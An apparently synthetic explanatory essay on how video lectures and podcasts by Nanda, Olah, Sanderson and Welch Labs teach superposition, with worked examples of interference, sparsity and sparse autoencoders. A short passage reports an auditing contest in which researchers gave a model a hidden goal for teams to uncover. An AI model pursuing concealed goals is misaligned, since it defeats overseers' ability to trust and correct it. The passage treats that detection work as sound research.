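# How video lectures, podcasts and popular explainers teach superposition in neural networks

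## What superposition is and who explains it

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with, because the representations overlap. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers by studying its internal numbers. Physicists also use the term for the adding of quantum states, but the hypothesis does not depend on quantum mechanics.

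In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the hypothesis prominent by producing the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several senses may be a sum of vectors for the separate senses. They left open how far their findings apply to large language models. Their paper is long and mathematical, but a newcomer can now first learn its central idea from a YouTube video or a podcast.

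### Directions, readings and neurons

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. The list at one point in the computation is called an activation vector. Two numbers mark a point in a plane, three mark a point in ordinary space, and longer lists mark points in spaces with too many dimensions to picture. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the vector's length in the language model GPT-3 as 12,288 numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

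A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and admits that the idea is fuzzy. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions but did not commit to any of them.

Most explainers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An active feature contributes a vector in that direction, and a stronger feature contributes a longer one. When several features are active, their vectors add, so strengths x₁ and x₂ along directions w₁ and w₂ give the activation vector x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features this way. It requires features to combine linearly, but the computation that detects a feature, such as the presence of Python code, can be arbitrarily complex.

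A later part of the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results. If the direction has length 1, the result is how far the activation vector extends along it. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of 0, so moving the activation vector along one doesn't change the reading of the other. But a space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions. The direction of any further feature must overlap with some of the others, which causes interference, the error that other active features introduce into a reading.

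A network takes many dot products at once, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Explainers mostly use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The resulting numbers are the neurons. ReLU acts on each number separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. Researchers have found many neurons like this in vision models, including ones that detect curves and cars. They have also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as dice and poetry.

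Language models seem to have many neurons with several meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. A neuron can fail that test without having several meanings, so the figure is a rough indication at best, but it suggests how seldom a short label fits. Superposition is one proposed reason. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron.

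### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of each arrow with itself is 1. With either of the others it is −1/2, the cosine of 120 degrees.

If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the other two are off, the activation vector is w₁, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0, and because they are negative, ReLU clips them to 0. The output is 1, 0, 0, the same as the input, even though three features were stored in two numbers.

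When features 1 and 2 are active together, the activation vector is w₁ + w₂, and each feature reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both are still visible, but at half their true strength. If all three features are active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
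| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two active features have unequal strengths, the weaker one can be lost entirely. If feature 1 has strength 0.4 and feature 2 has strength 1, the output for feature 1 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 before ReLU, and ReLU changes it to 0.

The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the features are active on any one input. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs, and the readings on those inputs are perfect. Two or more are active together on only about 0.03%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on half of all inputs.

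The alternative to overlap is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. If each feature is active with probability p, always at strength 1, a network that drops one feature and always guesses its average has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The three arrows have an expected squared error of 1.5p²(1 + p), which comes from two errors of 0.5 when two features are active together and three errors of 1 when all three are. The arrows have the smaller expected error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, it is about 65 times smaller.

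Real features may be much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, and that these people presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens.

The equilateral triangle is also the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, but it is not the only possible one. Sorensen, who wrote *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand* after struggling to picture interference concretely, works through a layout in which feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. When only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.9, the readings are 0, 0.9 and −0.9, and ReLU again removes the false −0.9. When all three are active, at strengths 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the readings before ReLU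 are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so feature 1 is intact but features 2 and 3 have nearly cancelled.

The triangle makes superposition look too easy because all its overlaps are negative, and ReLU can remove negative overlaps. With five arrows in the plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, an active feature gives each of its two nearest neighbours a false reading of about +0.31, which ReLU lets through. The network then needs a bias, a constant added to each reading before the ReLU, that is negative enough to push these false readings below zero.

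### Distributed, polysemantic, or in superposition

Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. People often confuse it with distributed representation, in which a feature is spread over many neurons, and with polysemanticity, in which a neuron has several meanings.

Features can be distributed across neurons without being in superposition. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents two features, "dog" and "car". If "dog" activates neurons 1 and 2 while "car" activates neurons 3 and 4, both features are distributed, but each neuron responds to only one feature, and the two features use only two of the four available dimensions.

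In the next example, two neurons both rest at 1. Feature A raises both by 0.5. Feature B raises the first by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The sum of the two changes still gives the strength of A, and the difference gives the strength of B, even when A and B are active together. The two features have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about codes of any size, explaining that every neuron can help represent every input even when there are no more features than dimensions.

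The triangle is the opposite case, superposition without a polysemantic neuron. Its two coordinates have not been through a ReLU, so strictly speaking they are not neurons, and as long as only one feature is active at a time, each output of the ReLU corresponds to a single feature. Nanda distinguishes this kind of superposition, which stores features, from superposition among neurons, where the network also has to compute with the overlapping features. Superposition for storage is hardly surprising, since a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in each vector almost has to hold more features than dimensions. If a layer of neurons represents more features than it has neurons, some of those neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not always mean there is superposition, because they can also come from features that are merely not aligned with the neurons,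 like A and B above.

"Distributed" is also ambiguous, as Olah (2023) shows in *Distributed Representations* with an example from Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible coloured shapes. Eight neurons can represent them if four stand for colours and four for shapes, so that a red square switches on two neurons. Olah calls this composition, and it involves no superposition, since every colour and every shape has its own neuron. Four neurons are also enough if each object gets its own pattern of on and off, because four neurons have sixteen such patterns. The features are then the objects themselves, and they are in superposition, but this code cannot represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time. Olah regards the two strategies as competing because composition needs features that combine freely, while superposition needs features that seldom occur together. A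 network can still mix them when its features are sparse.

According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, many researchers and grantmakers confuse polysemanticity with superposition, and some therefore propose to "solve superposition" with methods that work only on an easier problem. In the easier problem, there are no more features than neurons and the features' directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes is enough to give each feature its own axis. Rotation can't do this when there are more features than dimensions.

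A comment under the post raises another possibility, that the neuron tracks a single concept the observer does not know. For example, someone who did not know thermodynamics would see a direction for entropy rise both with temperature and when two gases mix, and would probably call it polysemantic.

None of this makes superposition a bad explanation. In the same post, the author concedes having no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of what researchers observe. But a neuron that fires for both dice and poetry only shows polysemanticity, and a teacher who presents it as a picture of superposition hasn't shown that superposition is the cause.

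### Seven explanations

Seven recordings from December 2022 to December 2025 show how these ideas have spread beyond the people who developed them. They differ in format and how much they expect of the audience. In the earliest, *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda reads through the paper with Jess Smith about three months after its publication. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, appears twice, so readers can compare what he tells researchers with what he tells the public. Olah (2023) addresses a workshop in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Fridman interviews him after two of his Anthropic colleagues in *Dario Amodei*, episode 452 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, who both build or study language models for a living, explain the ideas in conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

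The remaining three come from professional explainers. Grant Sanderson's lesson for his channel 3Blue1Brown is available as a film and as the text by Sanderson and Sun. The other two are films from Stephen Welch's channel. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) moves from superposition to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features. Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) covers a small network that does arithmetic as if on a clock face. The second film is included because clock-like features challenge the idea that a feature is a single direction.

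| Date | Explanation | Speaker | Form and length | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Nanda, walkthrough | Neel Nanda, Jess Smith | Video reading of the paper's main ideas | People getting into interpretability research |
| February 2023 | Olah, lecture | Chris Olah | Talk with questions, 41 minutes | AI researchers, some of them sceptical |
| March 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Trenton Bricken, Sholto Douglas | Interview, about three hours | Technically curious listeners |
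| August 2024 | Sanderson and Sun | Grant Sanderson | Animated lesson, about 23 minutes, and text | Viewers following a course on deep learning |
| November 2024 | Fridman | Chris Olah | Last part of an interview of over five hours | General public |
| December 2024 | Welch Labs, first film | Stephen Welch | Narrated film; superposition enters at 6:28 | General viewers with an interest in AI |
| December 2025 | Welch Labs, second film | Stephen Welch | Narrated film, just over 34 minutes | General viewers with an interest in AI |

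Other explanations are easy to find. Latent Space's podcast with Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, *The Utility of Interpretability*, reaches superposition after 37 minutes, and Nanda (2024) gave another introductory talk on the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability*. But the seven already include Anthropic's researchers and Nanda, and the two Welch Labs films and Sanderson's lesson add teachers from outside the research groups.

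## A researcher's walkthrough of the Toy Models paper

Neel Nanda and Jess Smith published their reading of *Toy Models of Superposition*, which lasts about two and a half hours, on 27 December 2022. Nanda had worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic but had not co-written the paper. By the time he recorded a February 2023 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he was working independently and making teaching material for people who wanted to enter the field.

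They talk through the paper and offer intuitions. On the video's page, Nanda warns that they mostly stay with "high-level ideas and themes", and he offers a second part for anyone who wants the rest of the paper in detail. He also apologises for problems with the sound and the connection.

In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda credits the walkthrough format to Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who had filmed himself reading an interpretability paper and playing with its interactive graphics. For his first attempt, on an earlier Anthropic paper, Nanda talked into a laptop microphone for three hours, until 3 a.m. Several people told him they had read that paper without understanding it and that his video cleared it up. He later recorded more walkthroughs with a partner, partly because that made him less likely to put them off. When the interviewer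 mentioned listening to the walkthroughs at the gym, Nanda protested that the diagrams were the entire reason he hadn't made a podcast.

One viewer's notes, *Notes from the original paper*, record some of what the video adds, including that spaces with many dimensions have more room for nearly perpendicular directions than one would expect, and that reading features out of a compressed vector does not undo the compression. Nanda and Smith also discuss where a real language model might have to compress, including the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Nanda points out that a computer stores each coordinate of this vector with limited precision, which always makes the axes slightly special. In theory the axes mean nothing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs.

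### The experiment

Later explainers reduce the paper's main experiment to a few sentences or a picture. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could compress a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then recover the original.

Each number in the long list, x, stands for one feature. In every training example a feature is 0 with probability S, which is its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get the short list, h = Wx. W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the smaller space. To recover the features, the network multiplies h by the same matrix turned on its side, adds a bias to each result and applies ReLU:

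x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

For a single feature this comes to

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, the sum is the interference from all the other features, and bᵢ is the bias. These are the same dot-product readings as with the three arrows in the plane, except that here the network learns the arrows during training, and their overlap is not programmed in.

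Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a weighted sum of squared errors over all examples:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It represents how some features help a real network much more than others. In one run with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before it.

Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU as a comparison. It represented the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and left out the other fifteen, however sparse the data were. In a linear network, overlap between features reduces accuracy whether it is positive or negative, and representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. The ReLU changes this by setting negative outputs to zero.

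The best-known result is for five features of differing importance in two dimensions. If the features are independent, the last column of the table can be calculated from the sparsity alone.

| Sparsity | What the network learns | Inputs with two or more active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions | 26% |
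| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon | 8% |

To explain the change, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature dominate. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. The false reading of another feature j then adds to the loss Iⱼ × ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the sum inside the brackets is negative. Two features that point in opposite directions therefore don't interfere with each other if they are never active at the same time.

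The smallest case, two features in one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and the first has importance 1 and the second has importance r. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, the expected loss is r(p/3 − p²/4). If it represents the two features in opposite directions, with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the error on each equals the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is then (1 + r)p²/6. For two equally important features, opposite directions give a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p has to be below 16%.

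Whether a feature gets stored depends on its importance as well as its rarity. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity in this case. They found sharp transitions, which they call phase changes, between ignoring the extra feature, overlapping it with another and giving it the dimension to itself.

### What the negative bias does

One of the bias's two uses is to set the output for features the network leaves out. The output for such a feature is just the bias, and the best constant guess is the feature's average. At 80% sparsity that average is 0.1, so the bias is positive.

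When features form a pentagon, a negative bias cancels the false readings of 0.31 between neighbouring arrows. With arrows of length 1, a bias of −0.31 would be enough, but it would also lower the correct reading of a feature at full strength from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows raise the correct reading, but they also increase the false ones. An arrow length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45 correct both errors. The active feature then reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour reads 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.

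This makes weak features read too low. With the same settings, a feature at half strength reads 0.28, and one below about 0.31 reads zero. Strengths in the experiment range evenly from 0 to 1, so removing every false reading would do more harm than good. Training instead produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer arrows. People describe this as the network "filtering out" interference, but it also loses information.

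### Choices made before training

The pentagon came from training, but the experimenters supplied the five features, because nobody has a list of the true features of language or images to test against. They ask the reader to think of x as the neurons of a much larger, idealised network in which every neuron stands for one feature. This matches their working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that the definition is slightly circular, but this causes no problem in the toy model, where the third entry of x is the third feature by construction.

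An experimenter who has to guess the list of features can guess wrong. Nanda gives an example in The Inside View interview. Researchers had trained a network on the board game Othello and looked for directions that represented "this square is black" or "this square is white", but simple linear methods failed. Nanda then found that the network's directions represented "same colour as the player to move" and "opposite colour", a more useful distinction because the network played both sides.

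The features are also independent of one another, and in practice Elhage and colleagues gave them all the same sparsity. To get a regular pentagon, they made the features equally important too, with each active 5% of the time. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. They expect superposition in real networks to be uneven like this, and say they are far from a full theory of it. The regular pentagon was also hard to get because training in two dimensions often stopped at a worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

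Independence matters more than it may seem, and real features can violate it by excluding each other or by occurring together. Nanda describes a study of language-model neurons that detect compound terms such as "social security" and "blood pressure". A single token cannot complete both terms, so the two features never occur together, and a model can overlap them with almost no interference. Other features do occur together, as when a token is the word "elephant" and therefore also starts with E. The main experiment includes no pair like this, and such pairs caused trouble later, when researchers tried to recover features from real models.

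The pentagon comes from the paper's main experiment, where the network only has to copy its input. That experiment therefore shows superposition only for storage, not for computation. In a separate experiment in the paper, a small network computes absolute values in superposition.

The main result is that if a network has to preserve many sparse, independent features in a smaller space, and a ReLU can clean up the output, training will produce superposition. That is a real finding, and Nanda says he would probably have predicted failure because the setup looked "too divorced from real models". But it leaves open whether a language model's activation vectors are made of such features. The toy model also remains useful because the correct answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for taking networks apart, comparing the pieces the method recovers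 with the ones that should be there.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, in a larger run with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The values cluster at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The paper says this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Nanda told The Inside View that it was "too cute by half" and that he would bet against most of it appearing in real models. He did expect one result to carry over, that networks use more superposition as features get rarer. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, he also guesses that opposite pairs are the most likely arrangement to appear elsewhere.

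### What the long format keeps

Nanda has retold this experiment in a few minutes, which makes for a fair comparison, since the speaker and the paper are the same. In The Inside View interview he describes 20 features that are off most of the time, a squeeze into five dimensions, a map back up and a ReLU "to do some cleaning". He then explains why sparsity helps: if two features are each present with probability p, they coincide with probability p², which shrinks much faster than p. (He gives the chance that exactly one is present as 2p − p². That is the chance of at least one, and the right figure is 2p − 2p², but the argument survives.)

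The retelling is good and even mentions that the features are independent, but it leaves out the importance weights, the negative bias and the comparison with a linear network. The comparison is the most serious omission, because without it a listener can easily conclude that sparsity is enough for superposition, when in this experiment the ReLU is just as necessary.

A walkthrough shows the paper itself, including its equations, its figures and its authors' doubts, and a viewer can pause on any of them. It also lets another researcher disagree with the paper as the argument goes along. A short video seldom has room for both the pentagon and the choices behind it. The long format can't supply the background, though, so a viewer who doesn't know what a matrix does will probably get more from twenty minutes of animation than from two and a half hours of commentary.

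There is little evidence of how much viewers learned, and neither of the two sources cited here tested their understanding. Nanda reports praise from people who chose to write to him, and his example concerns his video on a different paper. A learner's notes on this paper, *Toy Models of Superposition, 2022*, call the video "super helpful" for readers with more time.

### Nanda on features, from 2023 to 2025

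Nanda's glossary defines a feature loosely and adds some doubts that general audiences rarely hear. For instance, it is unclear whether something that humans cannot interpret should count as a feature. A feature that is either present or absent also may not need its own direction. A network could represent three such features along the same direction, using 0.4 for feature A, 0.6 for feature B and 1.0 for feature C.

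He was more definite in a 2023 interview with The Inside View, where he said he found the linear representation hypothesis the most plausible. He gave the example of a direction along which the coordinate is 1 if the text is about the Eiffel Tower and 0 if it isn't. To explain superposition, he said a model might use 50 neurons to recognise the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each neuron also responds to a different set of a hundred other people, so all 50 fire together only for Yudkowsky. This example is closer to a real network than the pentagon is, because the neurons have to detect the person as well as store the result. He also admitted that good evidence from language models was scarce, and called it "kind of embarrassing" that the compound-word study was basically the first real case study.

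In a July 2024 talk, Nanda described a list of concepts that the model represents, such as gender and royalty, each with its own direction, so that "king" is roughly male plus royalty. He said the linear representation hypothesis had a fair amount of evidence but "has not yet been proven". Asked which accepted ideas might turn out false, he said it was "extremely plausible" that the hypothesis was only partially true, although he had seen no evidence of anything important that it missed. He was also optimistic about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. They looked like a way to find the concept directions, if those existed.

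A year later he was less hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he had once thought sparse autoencoders could be a game changer but now saw them as "a fairly useful tool". His main explanation is that researchers want features to be concepts people can understand, but nobody knows how to write that down as a training target, so they train for sparsity and hope that the resulting features are understandable.

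The latents an autoencoder finds don't always match concepts. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "is the word elephant". The second implies the first, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by leaving "starts with E" off whenever "elephant" is on. It ends up with a latent for words that start with E except "elephant" and perhaps ten others. While explaining this, Nanda interrupted himself to say, "Let's stop even using the word 'concept'". He said the autoencoder had found a direction, and this one was not a concept. Anyone who had learned to treat "direction" and "concept" as synonyms, as the dictionary picture encourages, would have trouble following him. He added that a newer type of autoencoder seems to reduce this particular problem substantially.

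Practical tests also influenced him. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that learns one direction from labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, again including Nanda, used simple methods to match the autoencoders' apparent successes on several other tasks.

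Sparse autoencoders still have uses despite these results, and Nanda complained that people had misread him as calling them worthless. He thinks they work best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. His example is a contest in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. A team using a sparse autoencoder won, and its one member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. A probe, by contrast, requires researchers to name the property beforehand, as they could with harmful intent.

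Nanda's larger change of mind was about the purpose of the field. On AXRP in early 2023, he compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into its source code, and said he held himself to the "extremely high standard" of understanding a system's internal cognition. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that "the ambitious vision just hasn't worked out very well". He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work it could check against practical tasks.

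Nanda still believed in superposition after he gave up hope of a complete account. In the July interview he described models as compressing millions of concepts into lists of perhaps ten thousand numbers, and he expected their tendency to represent concepts linearly to persist as their scale and design changed. Viewers of the 2022 walkthrough therefore learn a hypothesis he still holds, though he expected much more to come of it when he made the recording.

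## Chris Olah's lecture to researchers and his interview with Lex Fridman

On 26 February 2023, five months after Elhage and colleagues published their toy models, Chris Olah gave a talk at a workshop on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In November 2024 he spoke with the podcaster Lex Fridman for almost an hour. Olah was more open with the researchers about what he could not define, but he told Fridman far more about the mathematics that makes superposition plausible.

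Olah opened his lecture to the researchers, the harder of the two audiences, by recalling that a colleague of many years had told him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He guessed that some people in the room agreed and invited them to argue with him afterwards. He then said that the field's value for safety would "rise or fall" on the problem of superposition. He would like to be able to say that a model will never deliberately do a certain harmful thing in any situation, but a single rarely active feature that nobody has found could make that false.

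### Sparsity and the missing definition

Olah explains superposition in about two minutes of the talk. He says that "the essential thing is the sparsity of the features", and describes how the toy network represents more features as they become rarer. He doesn't mention the ReLU, which is just as necessary in that experiment, so a listener could easily conclude that sparsity is enough on its own.

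He also uses sparsity to explain why language models seem to have more superposition than vision models. Vertical edges appear all over a single photograph, but his own name, which many language models know, might appear once in a hundred million tokens. His other reason is what he calls the feature importance curve, which ranks everything a model could learn by how much it reduces the model's errors. If the curve falls steeply, only a few features are worth storing. In language it falls slowly because there are many moderately useful things to know, so more features are worth fitting into the same space.

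In answer to a question, Olah said that defining a feature was "extremely hard" and that he had no "super compelling definition". He didn't want to define features as properties humans understand, since a model may have concepts that people lack. He believed in his heart that a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but he didn't know how to make that precise. He offered the toy model as his best explanation, because there "we know exactly what a feature is".

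This answer is honest, but it can't settle what a feature is in a language model, because the experimenter chooses the toy model's features. When pressed again later, Olah argued that confusion about definitions can be productive, and cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos in which mathematics students keep replacing their definitions with more useful ones. He also described high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. His team found them before understanding them, and only later realised that this pattern often marks the boundary of an object. That is a good reason not to limit features to concepts people already have. However, these were single neurons, so the example doesn't help with features in superposition.

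### From car detectors to directions

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Olah starts with InceptionV1, a vision model from 2015 whose roughly 10,000 neurons he studied for about five years. One neuron detects cars. Its strongest inputs come from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and it responds to windows above and wheels below, which Olah calls a crude recipe for a car. The next layer has no car neuron. Olah says the model "hides a little bit of the car" in several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because something in that layer still represents cars, he wants a word for such things. He calls them features and describes them as "idealized neurons", the neurons researchers would have liked to find.

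Olah's definition of a feature as an idealised neuron is easier to grasp than anything in the talk, and he gives no sign of how much trouble defining the term had caused him. Two minutes later Fridman suggests that "the feature is a direction of activation", and Olah agrees. Listeners now have two definitions, which match only if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

He teaches that hypothesis in two parts. One is that the more a neuron or a combination of neurons fires, the more confident the model is that a car is present. In a nonlinear representation, firing between 1 and 2 might mean one thing and firing between 3 and 4 something else. He thinks networks could work like that, but it would be inefficient.

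Olah explains the other part, addition, with word embeddings, which turn each word into a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Similarly, "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy" gives "pizza". Gender can change without affecting royalty, and country can change without affecting the idea of food. Olah says the hypothesis is mostly about this ability to add things together.

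### Manifolds and caloric

Olah said yes before Fridman had finished asking whether the hypothesis holds for larger models. He then said that everything he had seen was consistent with it, but that the question was still open for some very small models. Other papers had described features that occupy a manifold, such as a curve or a surface, instead of a single direction, but Olah said that this "still seems like a linear representation".

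That depends on which part of Olah's explanation one applies. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the relative positions of pairs of American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They never gave it coordinates, but a linear probe could recover them from its vectors, explaining 98% of the variance for cities not used to train the probe. When they kept only the coordinate directions and replaced everything else with averages, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate directions, it fell to 22%.

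A city's position is the sum of an east–west part and a north–south part, so addition works, but distance along a direction doesn't represent strength. Moving further along the east–west direction leads to a different place, not to greater confidence in the same one, which is close to Olah's own example of a nonlinear representation. Prieto and colleagues call features like these value-coding and think they may be an exception to the hypothesis in its strict mathematical form. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The network represents longitude linearly along the east–west direction, but not "this is Denver." Olah can therefore defend his view, but it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against it.

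Olah accepts that the hypothesis may be wrong, but defends working on it with an analogy from his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist. People once thought that heat was a substance, caloric, which flowed from hot objects into cold ones. It was hard to design experiments to disprove this, and Olah says that believers in caloric developed the original combustion engines. He thinks it is useful for some researchers to assume a hypothesis and pursue it as far as they can, because they learn something even if it fails. This is a reasonable argument for working this way, but it gives no reason to think the hypothesis is true.

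### Too few dimensions for Italy

Olah introduces superposition with a counting argument. Word embeddings might have 500 or 1,000 dimensions. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a 500-dimensional embedding could hold only 500 concepts. Singular, plural, noun, verb and adjective would have to go in first, and he doubts that Italy would make the list, but the embedding also needs room for Japan and all the other countries. So if the linear representation hypothesis is true, concepts can't all have perpendicular directions.

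Olah's argument assumes that Italy needs a direction of its own. In his sushi example, pizza doesn't need one because it is a sum of other concepts. If Italy were also a sum of more basic features, 500 dimensions could represent more concepts than he suggests. There are probably still more than 500 basic features, but his argument doesn't show this.

Olah also describes a possible sign of superposition in InceptionV1. Even the model's cleanest neurons look less clean when they are barely active. When a curve detector fires at 5% of its maximum, the image often doesn't contain a curve. That could be noise or a trace of other features.

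Compressed sensing is his explanation of how the extra concepts fit. Projecting a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but if the original was mostly zeros, one can often get it back. Most text mentions neither Japan nor Italy, so their directions can overlap. He goes on to describe neural networks as possible shadows of much larger, sparser ones. (Anyone who reads the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript instead of listening has an extra difficulty, since it repeatedly prints "superstition" for "superposition".)

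### How compressed sensing works

Let z be a list of m feature strengths, of which at most k are not zero. Nobody sees z itself, only d measurements of it, each a weighted sum of its entries:

y = Az

Each column of the matrix A is one feature's direction, and y is the activation vector. With fewer measurements than features, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many lists z fit the same y.

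Sparsity rules out most of the feature lists that could produce y. If we knew which k features were active, only k unknowns would remain, and k independent equations would be enough to solve for them. The difficulty is finding out which features are active. The solution is unique if no two k-sparse lists produce the same y. Two such lists differ in at most 2k places, so it is enough that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent.

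The three arrows at 120 degrees show how feature strengths can be recovered from an activation vector. The arrows cancel only when all three have equal strength, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the activation vector unchanged. For example, strengths of (0.4, 1, 0), (0.5, 1.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 1.2, 0.2) for features 1, 2 and 3 all give the same vector. If strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, only the first list, in which feature 3 is off, is possible.

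It is also easy to compute. The three readings are −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7. Subtracting the lowest from each gives 0.6, 1.5 and 0, and dividing these by 1.5 gives 0.4, 1 and 0, which are exactly the right values. A ReLU would lose feature 1 because it would set the negative first reading to 0.

Subtracting the lowest reading is a nonlinear step, because which reading is lowest depends on the input. No linear procedure could recover the three features. A linear procedure gives the same result whether one adds the inputs first or the outputs afterwards. If it recovered each feature alone, it would have to return (1, 1, 1) when all three were active. But the activation vector is then zero, and a linear procedure always returns zero when given zero. The same reasoning applies whenever there are more features than dimensions.

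With a million features, nobody can try every possible set. The usual method is ℓ1 minimisation, which chooses, from all the lists that fit y, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Among the three lists above, that is again (0.4, 1, 0). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem that, with a suitable matrix of about k log(m/k) rows, this method recovers every k-sparse list exactly.

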